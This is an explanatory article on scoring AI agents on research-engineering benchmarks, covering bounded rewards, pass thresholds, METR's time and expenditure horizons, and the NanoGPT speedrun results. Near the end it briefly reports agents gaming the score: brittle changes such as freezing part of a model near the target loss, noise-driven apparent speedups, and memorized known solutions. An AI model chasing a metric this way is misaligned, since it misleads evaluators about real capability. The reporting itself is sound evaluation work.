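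The drawback of a smooth bound is that large differences past the reference look small. Halving the script's runtime from 94 seconds to 47 adds 0.12 to the reward, the next halving adds 0.07 and the one after that adds 0.05. Better results still score higher, whereas a hard cap gives every result beyond it the same score.

Averages of bounded rewards are also hard to interpret. An agent that matches the reference on two tasks averages 0.50, as does an agent that scores 0.20 on one and 0.80 on the other. On two copies of the script, scores of 0.20 and 0.80 would mean runtimes of about 209 and 4 seconds.

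Bespoke Labs averages over time as well. Its headline measure is the average reward an agent's best program so far holds during the 24 hours, measured on hidden test data:

(r₁Δt₁ + r₂Δt₂ + … + rₙΔtₙ) / T

Here rᵢ is the reward during interval i, Δtᵢ is the length of the interval and T is the total time. With a measure like this, the choice of scale can change which of two agents ranks higher, even on one task with one run each. Suppose one agent reaches 160 seconds almost immediately and never improves, while another makes no progress for 12 hours and then reaches 60 seconds. The first agent scores higher on the linear scale (0.63 to 0.60) and the latency reward (0.33 to 0.29), but lower on the log scale (0.50 to 0.71).

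Early starters and late improvers do appear in practice. GPT-6 Astra led in average reward for roughly the first three hours, and Claude Fable 5.1 led after that. By hour 22, Fable 5.1 had only a narrow lead on the measure because it also counts the early hours.

A bound can also go with a linear scale. In *AgenticBBO-Bench*, which Chen, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *A Closer Look at Agentic BBO*, describe, agents search for good settings by trying candidates and seeing only the resulting values. The reference is the best value that a standard numerical optimizer finds with the same number of trials. On tasks with no known optimum, the score depends on the linear score x:

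- Up to the reference, it is 0.6x.
- Past the reference, it is 1 − 0.4 · e^(−1.5(x − 1)).

The number 1.5 makes the two pieces have the same slope at the reference. Like the linear scale, this map depends on the units. The 47-second result would score 0.73 if the metric were runtime and 0.96 if it were speedup, a much wider gap than the one between the two rewards from Bespoke Labs.

### Passing at 95% of the human speedup

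A *threshold* gives a pass or fail instead of measuring the amount of progress. Epoch AI's *GSO* describes a benchmark built from speed improvements that programmers made to real software packages. The agent receives the code from before the improvement and passes if it achieves at least 95% of the programmer's speedup. If the script were a GSO task and the reference were the programmer's version, an agent would need a speedup of at least 0.95 × 2.89, or 2.75×, which is a runtime of 98.9 seconds or less.

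The scale then has no effect, because an increasing transformation keeps every result on the same side of the threshold.

This holds only if the threshold is a fixed result, such as 98.9 seconds. A normalized score of 0.5 corresponds to 183 seconds on the linear scale and 160 on the log scale. The difference is smaller near the reference, where a score of 0.95 corresponds to 103 seconds on the linear scale and 99 on the log scale.

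A pass mark discards most of the measurement. An agent that always reaches 100 seconds fails every time, just like one that never improves the script, and an agent at 98 seconds gets the same credit as one at 20. A pass mark also requires more runs to tell agents apart. With eight runs and a true pass rate of 50%, the measured rate typically varies by about 18 percentage points. Runtimes from eight runs could easily distinguish an agent that usually reaches 160 seconds from one that usually reaches 120, though both would probably have a pass rate of zero.

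### RE-Bench as pass or fail

METR uses thresholds to combine RE-Bench with tasks that have only right and wrong outcomes. The result is a *time horizon*, the length of task, measured by how long people take, at which an agent succeeds half the time. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, set the pass mark for each RE-Bench task at the average score of people who worked on it for seven to nine hours. They rate every RE-Bench task as eight hours long and fit this curve to an agent's results on all tasks:

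probability of success = σ(β · (ln h − ln t))

Here t is the task's length in human time, h is the agent's time horizon, β sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer, and σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)).

The logarithm still slightly affects the pass mark, because the pass mark is an average of scores and four of the RE-Bench tasks use log scores. Suppose two people get the script down to 94 and 200 seconds. The average of their log scores corresponds to 137 seconds, and the average of their linear scores to 147. An agent that reaches 140 seconds would therefore fail with log scores but pass with linear ones. Using the median of an odd number of human runs would avoid this.

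Pass rates have risen quickly. In the run logs that METR has released, Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed 3% of its RE-Bench runs, o3 19%, GPT-5 38%, Claude Opus 4.5 62% and Claude Opus 4.6 97%. These rates depend on the test setup as well as the model, since o3 passed 40% in the original measurements by Kwa and colleagues. METR (2026) compared the two Opus models on the four RE-Bench tasks in its current collection that Opus 4.5 did not always pass:

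| Task | Opus 4.5 | Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tune GPT-2 into a chatbot | 0% | 100% |
| Get GPT-3.5 to solve Rust problems | 25% | 100% |
| Predict the best training settings | 25% | 86% |
| Repair scrambled embeddings | 50% | 100% |

METR asked Anthropic whether it had trained on these public tasks, and Anthropic said it had not. Opus 4.6's time horizon was about 12 hours with all tasks included and 7 hours 11 minutes without the few public ones, and RE-Bench accounted for almost all of the difference.

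With Opus 4.6 at 97%, the pass/fail version can barely show whether a later model is better, but the raw runtimes and losses still could. METR's wider collection of tasks has the same problem, and METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable. In November 2026, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that capabilities relevant to AI research were getting harder to measure.

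When Kwa and colleagues fitted the curve to the continuous scores instead of passes, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's time horizon was nearly two hours, about twice the 56 minutes that METR had estimated from passes. The curve treats a score of 0.5 as a 50% chance of success. They think the continuous version captures more information from the RE-Bench tasks but overstates the time horizon, because it is easier to average 0.5 on a task than to match human performance half the time.

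### Converting a result into human hours

METR also describes the *continuous time horizon*, which is the amount of human effort that yields the agent's score. It keeps the whole measurement without requiring a choice of scale, but it needs a human curve that gives the result people reach after each amount of work. The table shows an invented curve for the fine-tuning script.

| Human work | Runtime | Linear score | Log score |
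|---|---|---|---|
| 0 hours | 272 s | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| 2 hours | 205 s | 0.38 | 0.27 |
| 4 hours | 160 s | 0.63 | 0.50 |
| 8 hours | 120 s | 0.85 | 0.77 |
| 24 hours | 94 s | 1.00 | 1.00 |

An agent that reaches 160 seconds has a linear score of 0.63 and a log score of 0.50. A person who works for 4 hours gets the same two scores, so the agent's continuous time horizon is 4 hours on either scale.

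Applying an increasing transformation φ to all scores does not change the continuous time horizon. Let H(t) be the human score after t hours, with higher scores better, and let a be the agent's score. The horizon is the smallest t for which H(t) ≥ a. After the transformation, it is the smallest t for which φ(H(t)) ≥ φ(a). Because φ is increasing, both inequalities hold for the same values of t, so the smallest t is the same.

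The proof covers linear scores, log scores with any valid floor, and bounded rewards that never level off completely. It doesn't hold for a hard cap, which gives different results the same score. The proof also assumes that the human curve comes from a single set of results. If researchers build the curve by averaging several people's scores at each hour, they have to choose a scale for the average. Using medians avoids that problem here too.

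Anthropic's hour equivalents for kernel speedups are a few points on such a curve. METR used the same idea to compare how much two models help people. *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (METR, 2026) describes a pilot study in which participants had eight hours to speed up a fine-tuning script with either Claude Fable 5 or Claude Opus 4.6, assigned at random. Those with Fable 5 took about 4.4 hours to reach the performance that those with Opus 4.6 reached in eight, so they were about 1.8 times as fast. Readers can understand that figure without knowing how hard it is to cut a second from the script's runtime.

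### Averaging hours over tasks

Evaluators who measure results in human hours still have to choose between a linear and a logarithmic scale when they average over tasks. Suppose agent A's results are worth 4 human hours on each of two tasks, while agent B's are worth 1 hour on one task and 10 on the other. B has the higher arithmetic mean, 5.5 hours to 4. If evaluators average the logarithms of the hours instead, which gives the geometric mean, A leads by 4 hours to 3.2.

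Plain hours are useful for estimating how much human work the agents could replace, because hours of labor can be added together. B's two results would have taken people 11 hours and A's would have taken 8. Log hours are better for describing an agent's typical level, since one very long task has less effect on the average.

Noise in the human times is another reason to use logarithms. METR estimates that 80% of individual attempts fall within a factor of about 3 of a task's true length, and it models the logarithm of that factor as a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 0.78. These errors are symmetric in log hours but not in hours, so for a task with a true length of 4 hours, the arithmetic mean of many attempts would be about 5.4 hours, 36% too high, while the geometric mean would be close to 4. Kwa and colleagues use the geometric mean of successful human times for much the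 same reason, and because it predicts agents' success better than the arithmetic mean.

A single failure makes the average of log hours minus infinity, because an agent that achieves nothing on a task has a horizon of 0 hours, whose logarithm is minus infinity. Evaluators can use the median task instead, or fit a curve to successes and failures, as METR does for its time horizon.

### The expenditure horizon

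The continuous time horizon depends on how much the agent was allowed to spend, because most agents do better with a larger budget. In July 2026, METR proposed the *expenditure horizon*, the budget at which an agent and people make the same gain. The agent achieves more than people on smaller budgets and less on larger ones.

The expenditure horizon is the largest x for which A(x) ≥ H(x), where A(x) is the agent's score after spending x dollars and H(x) is the human score for the same amount. Like the continuous time horizon, it depends only on which score is higher at each point, so applying the same increasing transformation to both scores cannot change it.

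The next table uses an invented agent on the NanoGPT speedrun, with METR's rounded estimate of $2,500 in human labor for each 1% gain.

| Agent's spending | Agent's gain | Human cost of the same gain | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| $100 | 0.4% | $1,000 | $900 |
| $500 | 0.8% | $2,000 | $1,500 |
| $1,000 | 0.9% | $2,250 | $1,250 |
| $2,500 | 1.0% | $2,500 | $0 |
| $5,000 | 1.1% | $2,750 | −$2,250 |

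The human cost column is the continuous time horizon in dollars instead of hours. The expenditure horizon is the point where that cost equals the agent's spending, which is $2,500 here. A sensible buyer would stop the agent at around $500, where the saving is greatest. METR considers this maximum saving a somewhat better measure of an agent's economic value, but finds the expenditure horizon easier to explain and estimate.

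### What METR's agents achieved

METR calculated expenditure horizons for its six agent runs from record 78 of the speedrun. Each run lasted up to five days, and each agent had 32 GPUs and could test its programs as often as it liked. Experiments made up about 70% to 90% of the cost in most runs, and METR thinks a better setup would have been much cheaper.

Training times vary from run to run, so an agent that tests hundreds of variants and keeps the fastest will appear to make progress even if none of them is really faster. If the noise has a standard deviation of 0.2%, the best of 100 equally fast programs will look about 0.5% faster than average. METR therefore timed each claimed improvement again with at least 40 runs. The gains by GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 vanished, so both had an expenditure horizon of $0. The other four models had horizons between $600 and $3,300.

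Claude Opus 4.8 had the longest horizon, at $3,300, and GPT-5.5's was $2,300. Both are small compared with the roughly $250,000 that METR estimates people's work on the whole contest was worth. The contest's maintainer reviewed the changes and rejected some as brittle, such as one that froze part of the model once the loss was close to the target. METR estimates that about 60% of Opus 4.8's speedup and 50% of GPT-5.5's came from changes the maintainer would accept, but a score based on training time alone would count the full speedup.

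The horizons also depend heavily on the assumed price of human work:

| Human cost of a 1% gain | Claude Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | $120 | $160 |
| $2,500 | $3,300 | $2,300 |
| $10,000 | $14,400 | $9,400 |

Raising the human price tenfold, from $1,000 to $10,000, lengthens Opus 4.8's horizon 120-fold, with most of the change coming between $1,000 and $2,500. At $1,000, people catch up when Opus 4.8 has gained only about 0.12%, while at $2,500 they catch up when it has gained about 1.3%. After that its curve is nearly flat, so quadrupling the price to $10,000 lengthens the horizon only about 4.4 times. METR says the models' order is roughly preserved, but GPT-5.5 leads at the lowest price. METR is very unsure of the human cost, so these horizons are informative only to about an order of magnitude.

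The Decoder pointed out that the runs left out newer models such as Fable 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Opus 5. Prime Intellect's *NanoGPT Speedrun Frontier* covers 153 runs by 18 models on the contest's other track, where the metric is the number of training steps. It scores each model by the share of a gap it closed: 81.7% for Fable 5, 53.6% for Opus 5 and 39.4% for Opus 4.8. These scores are linear and imply a target of 2,600 steps. Fable 5 would score 79.9% on a log scale, so the choice of scale hardly matters here. Neither score measures how much human work it would have taken to match Fable 5's result.

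### Limits of human effort as a yardstick

Human curves take a lot of human work to measure. Kwa and colleagues used more than 800 human attempts totaling 2,529 hours, mostly to get a single time for each task rather than a full curve. Long tasks are the hardest to cover. When METR (2026) expanded its collection to 31 tasks of at least eight hours, it had measured human times for only 5 and relied on estimates for the rest.

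The human time assigned to a result also depends on who does the work. On a small set of real software problems at METR, outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the people who maintained the code. On one problem, a maintainer needed 5 minutes and a contractor 81. The same agent result could therefore count as 5 minutes of human work or more than an hour. This difference is much larger than most differences between linear and log scores, although it matters less for comparing agents if the same people provide the curve for all of them.

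Human progress can come in jumps. Suppose people get a program down to 150 seconds by hour 4, stay there until hour 12, and then find a change that brings it to 110. An agent that reaches 150 seconds gets credit for 4 hours, while one that reaches 149 gets credit for 12. Small errors in measuring runtime near a plateau therefore cause large errors in the credited hours. The expenditure horizon has a similar weakness when the human and agent curves are almost parallel, because a slight shift in either curve moves their crossing point a long way.

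Agents may also have memorized the human solutions. METR first ran agents from a much older record, number 12, and set those results aside after finding that the models had memorized later records. Claude Opus 4.7 wrote that it would apply "known speedrun improvements". Converting such a result into human hours would give the agent credit for work it had memorized. Starting from a recent record avoids this problem, but recent records may already contain the improvements that agents find most easily. An AI system set at least one record before number 78.

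The most serious limit is that an agent can do better than people would with any amount of effort. No amount of work on the invented human curve leads to 47 seconds, so an agent with that result has no continuous time horizon, only a lower bound. The expenditure horizon has no finite value once an agent leads at every budget. In that case, METR suggests comparing the costs of reaching a fixed result. If people need $1,200 to get the script to 120 seconds and an agent needs $60, the agent costs one-twentieth as much. This ratio does not depend on the scale either, but it can differ between targets, and it exists only for results that people have reached.
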